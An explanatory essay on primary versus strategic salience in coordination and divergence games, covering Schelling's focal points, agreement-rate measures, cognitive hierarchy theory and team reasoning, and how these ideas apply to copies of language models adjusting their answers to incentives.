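# Primary and strategic salience: giving the same answer by default and adjusting answers to incentives

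## Default answers and answers chosen to match or differ

Two people who cannot communicate may still give the same answer to a question with many acceptable answers. The same answer may come to mind first for both of them, or each may be trying to match the other. Economists and philosophers have studied this difference since the 1960s. It has recently become relevant to artificial intelligence too, because copies of one language model (a program that generates text) tend to give similar answers, and anyone who uses many copies has reason to ask whether they will still do so when the incentives change.

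Suppose an experimenter asks three people, in separate rooms, to name a positive number. Ann earns a dollar for any positive number. Ben and a partner in another room each earn a dollar only if they name the same number. Carla and her partner each earn a dollar only if their numbers differ. Ann can say whatever occurs to her, and 7 would be a typical reply. Ben risks a mismatch if he says 7, because his partner may prefer 3 and is also trying to predict Ben's answer. Carla does best with a number her partner is unlikely to choose, such as 48,211.

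Ann has a picking task, Ben has a coordination task, and Carla has a divergence task. Experimenters also use a guessing task, in which a person earns money by predicting what someone in Ann's position said.

### Labels and focal points

Ben and his partner are playing a pure coordination game. Both win if their choices match and get nothing if they do not, and every match pays the same. With five options, the payoffs form a five-by-five table with 1s down the diagonal and 0s everywhere else. The payoffs give no reason to prefer one option over another, so a player who went by them alone could only choose at random. Real players can also use the options' labels, which are the names or descriptions that distinguish options with the same payoffs.

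Game theorists had largely ignored labels because they worked with bare tables of payoffs. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1980) argued that they could not ignore labels in games like Ben's, because players beat chance by using them. He meant this as advice as well as description, since a theory of correct play should not require players to discard details that would help them both win.

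Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* that without labels, naming the same side of a coin and naming opposite sides are equivalent games, because swapping one player's options turns either game into the other. Labels make matching easier than differing. Two people who want to match can both say heads, but two who want to differ cannot settle who should say heads and who tails unless they have some further cue, such as their own names.

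Schelling called an option like heads a focal point, meaning one on which players' expectations converge without communication. His opening example is a couple who lose each other in a department store without having agreed where to meet if separated. The husband cannot just predict where his wife will go, because she will go where she thinks he will go, which depends on where she thinks he expects her to go, and so on without end. Yet such couples have a good chance of meeting, because some place may seem obvious to each of them, and obvious to the other too.

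He tried a series of similar problems on what he called an unscientific sample, about forty people for most questions. In each problem, people tried to give the same answer as a partner or as everyone else.

| Question | Commonest answer | How many gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Name heads or tails | Heads | 36 of 42 |
| Where in New York City to meet someone who is also guessing | The information booth at Grand Central Station | More than half |
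| At what time to meet there | Noon | Nearly all |
| Tick one of sixteen squares in a grid | Upper left corner | 24 of 41 |
| Write a positive number | 1 | Two-fifths |
| Name an amount of money, to keep if everyone names it | $1,000,000 | 12 of 41 |
| Divide $100 between pile A and pile B | Fifty-fifty | 36 of 41 |

These results are informal and come from a small, local group, whose location probably affected the answers. Schelling found his respondents in New Haven, Connecticut, and suspected that this partly explained why people chose Grand Central. But the general finding doesn't depend on precise figures, because people choosing at random among all positive numbers, or all the places in New York, would almost never match, and these respondents often did.

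Schelling asked people to vote for the eventual winner of a second ballot, given the results of the first. When Robinson had led Jones by 29 votes to 28, 20 of 22 respondents chose Robinson. Schelling then tied the two candidates at 28 votes each, intending to show how hard it is to coordinate on a tie. To his surprise, 16 of 18 respondents chose Jones, apparently because Jones came earlier in the list.

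Schelling thought uniqueness was as essential to a focal point as prominence. The lost couple cannot meet at the "lost and found" if the store has several. He tested this with maps on which two parachutists had to find each other. People chose the crossroads on a map with many houses and one crossroads, and most chose the house on a map with many crossroads and one house. On one map of the second kind, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who preferred a crossroads chose four different ones. A house may be more striking than a crossroads, but players choosing among three equally striking houses have only a one in three chance of meeting, and a player who sees this will look for something that occurs once.

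The same reasoning explains why players trying to match choose 1. Schelling wrote that most people who are simply picking a positive number choose numbers like 3, 7, 13, 100 and 1. That list is long and has no clear winner, so a player trying to match may stop asking which number people like and look for a rule that would lead everybody to the same number. The positive numbers have a smallest member but no largest one to compete with it, so the rule "take the smallest" gives 1.

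How the problem is presented still matters. A coordination table with infinitely many rows and columns is formally the same game as "name a positive number", but Schelling found that minorities of players were less likely to gather at 3, 7 or 13 when given the table. The rows are already in order, so a player thinks of the first one before thinking of lucky numbers.

### Primary, secondary and Schelling salience

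An option can evidently stand out in more than one way. The number 7 stands out to people who are just picking a number, while 1 stands out to people who are trying to match someone else's choice. In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) distinguished three kinds of salience, and their terms for them are still used.

An option has *primary salience* to the extent that people tend to choose it when they have no reason to prefer any answer. For example, imagine a woman of forty-one at a university where most students are about twenty. If she is asked in 2026 to write down any year she likes, she may well write 1985, her birth year, because it comes to mind easily and nothing is at stake.

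An option has *secondary salience* to the extent that people choose it because they believe it has primary salience for others. If the same woman is offered money for predicting what year another student wrote, she assumes that other students also write their birth years, so she answers 2006, the most common birth year among students. She is still inclined to write her own birth year, but that inclination is no longer relevant. A classmate born in 2006 would write 2006 whether he was following his own inclination or predicting another student's answer, so an observer who saw only what he wrote could not tell which he was doing.

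Beliefs about other people's inclinations can have several levels. In 1936, John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers choose the prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose choice comes closest to the average preference. Each reader has to set aside personal taste and consider the taste of the others, who are doing the same. Ballestero and colleagues give this as a prominent example of secondary salience. Schelling quoted the same passage but denied that it solves his own problem, insisting that coordination is not a matter of guessing what the average person will do.

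Schelling's own idea is closer to *Schelling salience*, which an option has when people choose it because a rule for finding a shared answer singles it out. The number 1 is the clearest example, because Ben can arrive at it without any belief about which numbers people pick idly. Ballestero and colleagues give the example of the Eiffel Tower as a place to meet in Paris. This example is less clear, because the tower is also the first thing in Paris that many visitors would name, so a traveller might go there because of secondary salience alone. Schelling's book has an example without this ambiguity. In 1959, Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison proposed that anyone listening for signals from another civilisation should tune to 1420 megacycles, the emission line of neutral hydrogen, since every observer in the universe must know that frequency. They had no information about which frequencies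 aliens like and were looking for a standard that both sides could find.

One objection is that more than one rule yields a unique answer. "Take the smallest number" does, but so does "take the smallest prime", and players who follow different rules will not match. Schelling thought that logic usually helps only after imagination has found a clue to work on, and that "any key that is mutually recognized as the key becomes the key". Requiring a unique answer excludes some rules but leaves more than one, which may be why only two-fifths of his respondents chose 1.

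Unlike primary salience, secondary and Schelling salience depend on what a player is trying to achieve with others. Here, *strategic salience* refers to both, although it is not part of the 1994 terminology.

The idea behind primary and secondary salience predates the terms. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis asked how Schelling's respondents had coordinated so well. He called an option salient if it was unique in some conspicuous respect, even if it was uniquely bad. He suggested that people might all tend to pick the salient option when they have no stronger reason for choosing. They might also expect each other to have that tendency and act on the expectation, or expect each other to expect it. He thought a mixture of these was more likely than any one alone.

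Lewis added that once people have such expectations, it does not matter whether anyone would have picked the salient option as a last resort. Each person now has a good reason to choose it, because the others will choose it too. Secondary salience can therefore rest on a mistake. If all the students at a university believe that the others write down their birth years, they can coordinate on 2006 even though most of them would have written something else by default.

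In *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone*, Robert Sugden describes Lewis's account as apparently the first attempt to explain focal points with the formal tools of conventional game theory, and adds that Schelling's explanation may have been different. This division persists between cognitive hierarchy theory, in which each player responds to others who reason less deeply, and team reasoning, in which players look for the rule that would be best if they all followed it.

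In April 2026 Ballestero and colleagues applied the distinction to AI agents. They drew on the idea of algorithmic monoculture, which Kleinberg and Raghavan analysed in 2021 and which concerns the effects of many decision-makers relying on the same or similar algorithms. *Primary algorithmic monoculture* is the baseline similarity of AI agents' actions. *Strategic algorithmic monoculture* is the agents' adjustment of that similarity in response to incentives, and it includes counterparts of both secondary and Schelling salience. Agents can reduce their similarity as well as increase it, so the newer scheme also covers games that reward differing, which the older experiments did not include. Carla too can use what she knows about favourite numbers, but only to decide which numbers to avoid.

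### Separating the default from the response to incentives

Suppose two people, or two copies of a language model, both name Paris when asked for a city. Paris may have been the first city that came to mind for both, each may have chosen it because the other was likely to, both may have applied the same rule, or they may have matched by luck. Repeating the same task with many more pairs would show whether the match was luck, but it would not distinguish between the other three explanations, because they all predict frequent agreement on Paris.

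In Schelling's most famous result, 36 people said heads when trying to match. Many of them might have said heads if he had merely asked them to name a side of a coin, so the result doesn't show how much trying to match affected their answers. His discussion of numbers is more informative because it includes people who were only asked to pick a number. Those people had several favourites, while people who were trying to match leaned towards 1. Trying to match must therefore have changed some people's answers, though Schelling didn't report how many pickers chose each favourite.

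Ballestero and colleagues isolate the effect of incentives by keeping the question fixed and varying only which answers are rewarded. They ask for an answer such as a letter of the alphabet or a city, and assign each subject to one of three tasks. The picking task rewards any valid answer, the coordination task rewards matching a partner's answer, and the divergence task rewards differing from it. The partner is always of the subject's own type, human or language model. For each task, they calculate the agreement rate, which is the probability that two independently drawn agents give the same answer. The rate in the picking task is the *baseline similarity*, and the change from it when matching or differing is rewarded is the *strategic adjustment*. If the groups are otherwise alike, only the incentive can explain the change. Ballestero and colleagues found that both people and language models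 adjusted in the rewarded direction.

A guessing task can help distinguish two reasons why people change their answers when trying to match. If students who are trying to match and students who are predicting a picker's answer both mostly write 2006, secondary salience, or choosing what one expects others to pick, is enough to explain the matchers' answers. If the matchers instead write the current year, which few pickers choose and few guessers predict, beliefs about what people pick would not directly explain their answers. A rule of choosing the unique year would, because there are many birth years in a lecture hall but only one current year.

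An unchanged agreement rate in such a comparison does not prove that nobody reasoned about a partner. If nearly everyone says heads by default, people who think hard about matching will also say heads, so the rate can hardly change. The same applies to the classmate born in 2006.

Subtracting the pickers' agreement rate from the matchers' can also hide a change in which answers people give. Suppose 30 per cent of pickers say 7 and 30 per cent of matchers say 1, with the rest of each group scattered equally widely. The agreement rates are the same, so the strategic adjustment is zero, even though the most common answer has changed. Now suppose the rate is 10 per cent among pickers and 40 per cent among matchers. The 30-point difference measures how much the incentive changed the rate, but it doesn't show that the other 10 points, a quarter of the matchers' agreement, are default agreement.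 That depends on whether the matchers are agreeing on the pickers' answers or on new ones, which can only be determined by looking at the answers.

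## What similarity is worth when matching or differing is rewarded

Suppose each player can answer only blue, red or green. Ben and his partner each earn 1 if they name the same colour and 0 otherwise, while Carla and her partner each earn 1 if they name different colours and 0 otherwise. These payoffs let us measure how much agreement helps Ben and hurts Carla.

Three colours make nine possible pairs of answers, of which three match and six differ. With n options, n pairs match and n × (n − 1) differ. Each winning pair is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player could do better by changing only their own answer. Ben therefore has three equilibria and Carla has six, all equally good.

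### What random choice guarantees

If a player ignores labels, her strategy stays the same when someone renames the colours. She must therefore choose every colour with the same probability, because if she favoured blue, her strategy would change when blue and red swapped names. *Local Coordination and the Geometry of Social Networks* (2026) contains this argument for two options, where a strategy that stays the same when the actions swap names must give each a probability of one half. The players in that paper can still coordinate because they exchange messages before they act, which Ben and Carla cannot do.

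Choosing uniformly at random also has the advantage that its success rate does not depend on the partner. If Ben gives each of three colours an equal chance, he matches his partner a third of the time, whether the partner always says blue, always says green, or mixes the colours in any proportion. Carla, choosing in the same way, differs from any partner two-thirds of the time. Ballestero and colleagues prove that, with n possible answers, uniform random choice guarantees an expected payoff of 1/n when matching is rewarded and (n − 1)/n when differing is rewarded. No strategy guarantees more, because the partner may be choosing uniformly too, and then every answer has the same 1/n chance of matching.

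If players choose at random, differing is easier than matching whenever there are more than two options. Two players who each name a random letter of the alphabet will match about 4 per cent of the time and differ about 96 per cent. This comparison leaves out labels, which help players to match.

### The agreement rate and its lower limit

Suppose 50 per cent of people in a picking task say blue, 30 per cent say red and 20 per cent say green. Two independent pickers both say blue with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. They both say red with probability 0.09 and both say green with probability 0.04, so their agreement rate is 0.38.

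The same method works for agents from two different populations. For each answer, multiply its share in one population by its share in the other, then add the results. If the shares are p₁ to pₙ in one population and q₁ to qₙ in the other, then

agreement rate = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₙqₙ

When both agents draw from the same distribution, this becomes the sum of the squared shares.

Measuring the rate within a group of real subjects requires a correction, because nobody can be their own partner. Suppose that of ten pickers, five say blue, three red and two green. Summing the squared shares gives 0.38 again, or 38 matches among 100 ordered pairs, but ten of those pairs match a person with himself. Leaving them out gives 28 matches among 90 pairs, or 0.31. If m people out of N give a particular answer, that answer contributes m(m − 1) / [N(N − 1)] to the rate. The correction matters little in large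 groups. With a thousand people in the same proportions, the rate is 0.379.

Each success has a payoff of 1, so the average payoff is the agreement rate in the coordination task and 1 minus the agreement rate in the divergence task. The table compares four ways two agents might choose among the three colours.

| How the two agents choose | Agreement rate | Payoff if matching pays | Payoff if differing pays |
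|---|---|---|---|
| Both draw from the 50/30/20 distribution | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Both choose uniformly at random | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Both always say blue | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One always says blue, the other always says red | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Uniform choice is the best that two independent agents can do at differing if they share one distribution. The sum of squared shares equals 1/n plus the sum of the squared distances between each share and 1/n. Those squared distances cannot be negative, so the agreement rate cannot be lower than 1/n, and it reaches 1/n only when all the shares are equal. In the example, the distances contribute 0.047, which added to one-third gives 0.38. (The ten pickers scored slightly less than a third only because the group was so small. Once someone who said blue has been drawn, fewer such people remain to be the partner.)

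The normalised coordination index multiplies the agreement rate by the number of options, which puts this lower limit at 1 for every question. The three-colour example scores 1.14, so its pickers agree 14 per cent more often than random choosers would. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) reports this index for questions with fixed lists of answers. The index is less useful for open questions such as "name a city", which have no definite number of options.

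The index also depends heavily on the length of the list. If an experimenter adds 27 colours that nobody chooses, the agreement rate stays at 0.38 but the normalised index rises from 1.14 to 11.4. Perfect agreement scores 3 on the short list and 30 on the long one. Averaging the index over several questions therefore gives great weight to the questions with the most options.

### How two agents can do better than chance at differing

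A 50/30/20 split between blue, red and green can arise in two ways. Half of the people might always say blue, 30 per cent always red and 20 per cent always green. Or each person might be undecided, saying blue 50 per cent of the time, red 30 per cent and green 20 per cent. Two strangers drawn from either population agree at a rate of 0.38, and asking each person once would not reveal which kind of population it is. The difference matters when using copies of one agent. Copies of a person who always says blue would always match, while copies of an undecided person would differ 62 per cent of the time if their choices were independent.

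Two independent agents choosing among three colours need different distributions to differ more than two-thirds of the time, but the distributions need not be complete opposites. If one agent chooses blue, red and green with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and the other with probabilities of 20, 30 and 50 per cent, their agreement rate is 0.10 + 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.29. This is lower than the one-third rate for two agents who choose uniformly at random, even though each agent would agree with an independent copy of itself at a rate of 0.38.

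Identical agents have no such difference to exploit. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) gives the example of two robots that start midway between two charging bays, each with room for one robot. The paper argues that if the robots are identical and choose at the same moment without communicating, they will make the same choice whatever strategy they follow. This is true if their programs are deterministic, but if each robot tossed its own coin, they would go to different bays half the time.

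Independent, identical agents with two options can also differ at most half the time, unless something gives them separate roles. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, create roles by having each agent draw a random number and broadcast it to the others. Agents running the same program can then act differently according to how their numbers rank. In a two-player game that rewarded only different actions, agents trained with this ranking succeeded every time, while the same system without it succeeded about half the time. The method requires communication, so it would not help Carla.

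### Reasoning about common and rare answers

Suppose both players know the 50/30/20 distribution, and each expects the other to answer as a picker would. When matching is rewarded, blue is the best answer because it has a 50 per cent chance of matching. If both players reason this way, both say blue and are certain to match. A player who realises that her partner has reasoned the same way has even more reason to say blue.

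When players are rewarded for giving different answers, green is the best answer against a picker, because four in five pickers say something else. But if both players reason this way, both say green and fail. If they had answered without thinking about each other, they would have succeeded 62 per cent of the time.

Thinking further ahead doesn't solve the problem. A player who foresees that her partner will say green can switch to blue or red, but a partner who reasons the same way will switch too. If both use the same rule to choose between blue and red, they will match again. Choosing uniformly at random is the only strategy that is a best reply when both players use it. Under any other shared strategy, some colours are less likely than others, and each player would gain by naming the least likely colour more often.

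In the coordination task, choosing each colour with equal probability is also an equilibrium, but a fragile one. If blue becomes even slightly more likely than the other colours, both players do best to say blue. A small difference in salience can therefore grow into complete agreement when matching is rewarded. When differing is rewarded, it instead gives each player a reason to move away from the more salient answer.

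The economist W. Brian Arthur described a similar problem with a larger group in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994). He imagined a hundred people who decide each week whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only if fewer than sixty come. No forecast of attendance can be correct if everyone shares it: "If all believe few will go, all will go", and if everyone expects a crowd, the bar will be empty.

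Arthur's simulated bar-goers nonetheless did fairly well. He gave each of them a different set of forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and each followed whichever of their rules had been most accurate so far. Average attendance settled at sixty, although the rules in use kept changing. This result depended on the bar-goers having varied rules. Arthur noted that if every rule forecast fewer than sixty, all hundred would turn up every week. The result also depended on feedback, which players who meet only once do not have.

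Slow feedback can make people alike. *The hipster effect* (Touboul, 2014) models people who choose between two styles and try to oppose the majority. When they are too slow to detect the trend, they all adopt the same style and then all switch to the other. Carla and her partner are in a worse position, since each learns the other's choice only when the game is over.

Differing is much easier when there are many rare answers to choose from. Carla's 48,211 is a good choice because there are many other numbers like it. If she and her partner each pick at random from the same thousand obscure numbers, they will match on average only once in a thousand games. Two players can reason the same way and still usually differ, as long as their reasoning leads them to a large set of answers and they choose from it independently. They will match if it leads them both to a single answer, as it does when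 green is the only colour that few people name.

Players may fail to choose at random even when they can do no better. Wolff (2021) found that people's choices bunched on the same options in a pure game of differing, where the equilibrium is to choose uniformly at random. The pattern was the same when people simply bet on one of the options. Wolff proposes that many players start to reason strategically, cannot rule out any option, and then just bet on one. If so, players who have thought about their partners may still give much the same answers as players who have not.

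### Comparing how much two groups adjust

The simplest way to state a group's strategic adjustment is as the percentage-point change in its agreement rate. Because the agreement rate determines the average payoff, this change is also how much more players earn than they would have by giving their default answers.

Groups with different baseline rates of agreement have different amounts of room to change. When matching is rewarded, a group that starts at 38 per cent can gain 62 percentage points, but one that starts at 66 per cent can gain only 34. Dividing the increase by the largest possible increase adjusts for this, giving the share of the possible gain that the group achieved. When differing is rewarded, dividing the fall by the baseline gives the share of baseline agreement removed.

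These measures can rank two groups differently. Suppose both groups answer from the long list of thirty colours, but their pickers use only blue, red and green. Group A's pickers choose these in the familiar shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, so its baseline is 38 per cent. Group B's pickers choose them in shares of 80, 10 and 10 per cent, so its baseline is 66 per cent. The other rates in this table are invented.

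| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate when picking | 38% | 66% |
| Agreement rate when matching pays | 69% | 90% |
| Increase in points | 31 | 24 |
| Share of possible gain achieved | 50% | 71% |
| Agreement rate when differing pays | 8% | 26% |
| Decrease in points | 30 | 40 |
| Share of baseline agreement removed | 79% | 61% |

When matching is rewarded, Group A's agreement rate rises by more points, but Group B's rises by a larger share of its possible gain. When differing is rewarded, Group B's rate falls by more points, but Group A's falls by a larger share of its baseline. A similar reversal occurs in the divergence results of Ballestero and colleagues, where the language models' average rate fell by more points than people's did, but by a smaller share of its baseline.

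The agreement rate itself shows how often two agents will choose the same thing, and by that standard Group A is better at differing and Group B is better at matching. The change in points shows how much the incentive added to each group's success. The two shares are better for comparing how responsive the groups are, because they account for each group's baseline. But they can be unreliable when there is little room for change. If a group's baseline is 2 per cent, a few chance matches can greatly alter the share of agreement that it appears to have removed.

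The share of baseline agreement removed can also reach 100 per cent only if agreement can fall to zero, which may not be possible. With only three colours, independent players who share a distribution will match at least one-third of the time on average. A group that started at 38 per cent could therefore remove at most about 12 per cent of its baseline agreement, even if every member chose each colour with equal probability. A low score would then be no evidence that the players had ignored the incentive, because the list is so short.

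### Detecting a change in the answers themselves

None of these measures shows whether the most common answer has changed, as it did when pickers favoured 7 and matchers favoured 1. For example, if 20 per cent of matchers say blue, 30 per cent red and 50 per cent green, their agreement rate is 0.38, the same as the pickers'.

Pairing pickers with matchers shows that the incentive changed the distribution of answers. If it had not, a picker and a matcher would also agree at a rate of 0.38, but they agree at a rate of only 0.29. The agreement rate between two groups is below the average of the rates within each group unless their distributions are identical. The shortfall is half the sum of the squared differences between the groups' shares for each answer, which is 0.09 here.

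The rate between groups is also informative when agreement has risen, because it depends on how popular the matchers' answers were among pickers. Suppose that every matcher says blue, the pickers' favourite. The agreement rate rises from 0.38 to 1, and a picker and a matcher agree half the time. If every matcher instead says green, the answer that pickers chose least, the rise is just as large, but a picker and a matcher agree only a fifth of the time.

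A real example falls between these extremes. When Ballestero and colleagues asked people in the United States to name a city, 14 per cent of pickers said Paris and 11 per cent said New York, their two most common answers. Among people who were trying to match, half said New York and 23 per cent said Paris. Based on the most common answers in each group, two matchers would agree about 30 per cent of the time, but a matcher and a picker only about 9 per cent. Most of the matchers' agreement therefore came from a change in how often people gave each answer. But the matchers mostly named the same two cities that were most common among pickers, as one would expect if they chose a city they thought would come to mind for others.

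## Rival explanations of how players find a shared answer

People who named Paris or New York when trying to match another player's answer may have predicted what others would say by default, as cognitive hierarchy theory suggests. Or they may have looked for a rule that would lead both of them to the same city, as team reasoning suggests. Because the two theories often predict the same answer, economists have had to look for games where their predictions differ.

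### Predicting what others expect

In *The general theory of employment, interest and money*, Keynes compared investors to entrants in his newspaper beauty contest. He thought both try to anticipate "what average opinion expects the average opinion to be". He called this the "third degree", the first two being to choose one's own favourites and to predict most people's favourites. He believed that some people went on to the fourth, fifth and higher degrees.

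The newspaper learns the competitors' preferences only from their entries, and every entrant is trying to predict the other entries, so the contest is much more like a coordination task than a guessing task. It would have been a guessing task if the newspaper had polled its readers on their real tastes and paid entrants for predicting the result. Nobody would then have needed to go beyond the second degree.

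Lewis explained how such a chain of expectations can end in a decision. A player puts himself in his partner's position and works through the partner's reasoning, which may include the partner's attempt to do the same for him. Suppose Ben thinks his partner expects him to say red. He infers that the partner, who wants to match, will say red, so he says red too. If Ben only has a belief about what his partner thinks Ben expects, he can work back to a choice in the same way, with more steps.

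Lewis thought people rarely have expectations about one another's expectations beyond about the fourth order, and that whatever justifies a complicated expectation usually justifies a simple one directly. Expectations of several orders help because each is a separate reason for the same choice. But the reasoning has to start from some expectation about what somebody will do. For new problems, Lewis started from people's supposed tendency to pick salient options as a last resort.

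### Cognitive hierarchy theory

Cognitive hierarchy theory turns this idea into a model. As Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal points revisited*, describe it, players reason at different levels:

- Level 0 players do not think about their partners at all.
- Level 1 players give the best reply to what they believe level 0 players do.
- Level 2 players give the best reply to the mixture of level 0 and level 1 players they expect to meet.

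The same pattern holds at higher levels, and every player above level 0 assumes that the others are at lower levels. Level 0 players, like the tendency in Lewis's account, might exist only in other players' imaginations.

Economists often assume that level 0 players choose each option with equal probability. The version that best fits games with labels instead assumes that they choose whatever has primary salience for them, as they would in a picking task. Call the distribution of their answers p0, and suppose again that it is 50 per cent blue, 30 per cent red and 20 per cent green. A level 1 player who knows this distribution says blue. A level 2 player expects blue to be the most common answer at level 0 and the only answer at level 1, so she also says blue, as does everyone at higher levels.

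Real players have not seen p0. They have to estimate it from their own tastes and what they know of other people's, so their beliefs about it differ. p1 is the distribution of answers when each player names the option she believes is the pickers' favourite.

Suppose each player remembers what a few randomly chosen people picked, gives the most common of those answers, and breaks ties at random. The table shows how p1 depends on the number of answers each player remembers.

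| Answers remembered | Blue | Red | Green | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.38 |
| 3 | 56% | 28% | 16% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 61% | 26% | 13% | 0.46 |

If every player remembers only one answer, or assumes that her own first thought is typical, p1 is the same as p0. With more evidence, p1 becomes more concentrated, because a player who thinks blue is only slightly more popular than red still says blue every time. Small differences in popularity among pickers therefore become larger among people predicting pickers.

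Players who act on their beliefs about each other can fail to find a shared answer if those beliefs conflict. If 90 per cent of pickers say blue and 10 per cent say red, two pickers agree 82 per cent of the time. If half the players wrongly believe that red is the favourite, two players who act on their beliefs agree only 50 per cent of the time.

The theory also predicts that guessers and coordinators will give much the same answers and agree at much the same rate. A guesser should name the option she thinks is most common in p0, and a level 1 player in a coordination task does the same. A level 2 player usually does too, because if she thinks blue is the pickers' favourite, she will normally expect level 1 players to think so.

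The prediction assumes that players think others share their view of p0. A player might have seen a survey showing that most pickers say green, but know that everyone else believes most pickers say blue. She should say green in the guessing task but may do better with blue in the coordination task. Such cases are probably rare when people answer questions about colours or cities without special information.

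### Team reasoning

Team reasoning starts from what would be best for the players together. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, illustrates it with two footballers who have no time to communicate. A has the ball and can pass left or right, and B can run left or right to meet the pass. They have a 10 per cent chance of scoring if both choose left, an 11 per cent chance if both choose right, and no chance otherwise.

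The day before the match, their coach tells both players to go right. A objects that right is a good choice only if B goes right, and that the coach has given B no more reason to do so than he has given A. Sugden argues that the coach and A are addressing different questions. The coach is explaining what the two players should do, while A wants to know what he should do given what he expects of B. Sugden credits the philosopher David Hodgson with first noticing, in 1967, that the usual theory of rational choice cannot answer A's question.

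A team reasoner works out which combination of choices would be best for the pair and does her part in it, without first predicting what her partner will do. Michael Bacharach and Sugden both used this idea to explain coordination, drawing on Schelling.

Unlike the footballers, who have one best combination, Ben and his partner have several, because every match gives the same payoff, so they have to compare rules for choosing. Sugden (1995), in *A Theory of Focal Points*, models this by giving each player a private description of the game that labels the options. A partly random process assigns the labels, so the two players may describe the game differently. A decision rule specifies which label to choose for every description a player might have. The players then judge the rules collectively, by how well they would do if they followed them.

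Consider a choice that Bardsley and Ule discuss, between Ford, Ferrari, Porsche and Jaguar. Suppose 30 per cent of pickers choose each of the three luxury brands and 10 per cent choose Ford. Two players could use one of these rules:

| Rule that both players follow | Agreement rate |
|---|---|
| Name the car you like best | 0.28 |
| Name a car that is most popular with pickers | 0.33 |
| Name the only ordinary brand | 1 |

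A team reasoner who thinks of all three rules chooses the last and says Ford. A guesser wouldn't use that rule, because Ford would match a picker's answer only one time in ten. She has to choose one of the luxury brands, but she can't tell which one a picker will name. Coordinators can therefore agree more than guessers do, even on an answer that few people give by default. Cognitive hierarchy theory can't easily explain that pattern if level 0 players answer like pickers. Researchers in Amsterdam and Nottingham looked for the pattern, and their results supported different theories.

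Team reasoning does not guarantee such a result. Each of the four cars is also the only one from its country, so "name the only Italian brand" would work just as well if both players used it. If pickers have a clear favourite, naming it may be the best rule available. Coordinators and guessers will then give the same answer under either theory, so matching answers are weak evidence against team reasoning.

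### Three options that pay 10 and one that pays 9

Unequal payoffs can distinguish the theories more clearly. Suppose two players choose among four options and earn money only if they choose the same one. Three of the options pay each player 10 and the fourth pays 9. The 10s have no names, and their positions don't help the players tell them apart.

Suppose two players choose among three options worth 10 and one worth 9, and are paid only if they choose the same option. A player who did not need to match would choose a 10. If level 0 players choose each 10 with a probability of 30 per cent and the 9 with a probability of 10 per cent, a level 1 player expects to earn 0.3 × 10 = 3 by choosing a 10 and 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 by choosing the 9. She therefore chooses a 10, and so do players at higher levels.

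A team reasoner compares what would happen if both players followed each rule. If both choose a 10, they have a one in three chance of choosing the same one, so each earns 3.33 on average. If both choose the 9, each earns 9 for certain. The odd option would still be better if it paid only 4.

Bardsley and Ule point out that this contrast depends on how players describe the options to themselves. If level 0 players choose at random among four separate options, they choose each one 25 per cent of the time. A level 1 player can then expect 2.5 from a 10 and 2.25 from the 9, so she narrowly prefers a 10. But players may see only two options, "any 10" and "the 9". If level 0 players choose at random between those, half of them choose the 9, and a level 1 player can expect 4.5 from the 9 and only 1.67 from a 10. A player who chooses the 9 may therefore be a team reasoner, or may be giving the best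 reply to someone she imagines choosing at random.

To distinguish these explanations, Bardsley and Ule ran a game that Herbert Gintis had proposed in 2003. Each player names a whole number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, each player gains that many units of money, and if they differ, each loses the larger number of units. Against a partner who chooses at random, the best answers are 2 and 3, with an average loss of 5.2 units, compared with 8 for answering 10. Two team reasoners would both say 10 and win 10 units each.

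Gintis expected team reasoning to fail badly in this game, but it fitted the most common behaviour. Neither theory predicted what everyone did. When Bardsley and Ule made the calculations harder, a few participants seemed to respond as if others were choosing at random. These results count against the version of cognitive hierarchy theory in which level 0 players choose at random. They are much weaker evidence against the version based on primary salience, since people may still coordinate on a city by predicting which one others will think of.

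### Gilbert's objection

Even if people choose salient options, reason may not require them to. In *Rationality and Salience*, Gilbert (1989) imagines that a kidnapper puts two strangers, Sally and Joe, in separate cells. Each has a board with red, blue, yellow and purple buttons. If they press the same colour, they will go free; otherwise they will die. Before they choose, they both hear a radio report about the president's birthday party, where the tablecloths, the waiters' jackets and all the food will be red. Red now stands out to both, and each knows that it stands out to the other.

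Gilbert assumes that Sally and Joe are rational in the game theorist's sense. They make no mistakes in reasoning, each tries to get the outcome they prefer, and they know all this about each other. They know nothing about how people usually behave in such situations.

Sally should press red if Joe will. To predict whether he will, she tries to reconstruct his reasoning, but Joe should press red only if she will, and he is trying to reconstruct hers. Neither reaches a reason to press red. Assigning probabilities does not help, because Sally has no grounds for thinking Joe is more likely to press red than blue.

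In another version, a radio announcer says that Sally and Joe both have a phobia of red and would do anything to avoid it. Red would stand out, but only because neither of them was expected to choose it. Gilbert takes this as further evidence that salience is not a reason in itself. Sally needs a belief about what Joe will do, and the salience of red may or may not give her one.

The philosopher Jane Heal argued that both players have good reason to choose the salient option because it is the only way, or the most reliable one, to coordinate. Gilbert replies that any colour would work equally well if both pressed it. Red is more reliable only if people tend to choose what is salient, and Heal had said that players do not need to rely on this tendency. Gilbert grants that if anything can help Sally and Joe, it must be the salience of red, but she denies that this gives them a reason to press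 it.

Her argument is about ideal agents with very little information. She accepts that people can solve these problems very reliably if they have the right instincts, and thinks they may do so without reasoning.

### Tendencies as an answer

Lewis's account avoids the objection because it does not derive a choice from salience alone. If Sally believes that people tend to press the button that stands out, she has a reason to expect Joe to press red, and therefore a reason to press it herself. Gilbert agrees and presents her argument as a defence of Lewis's position against Heal's.

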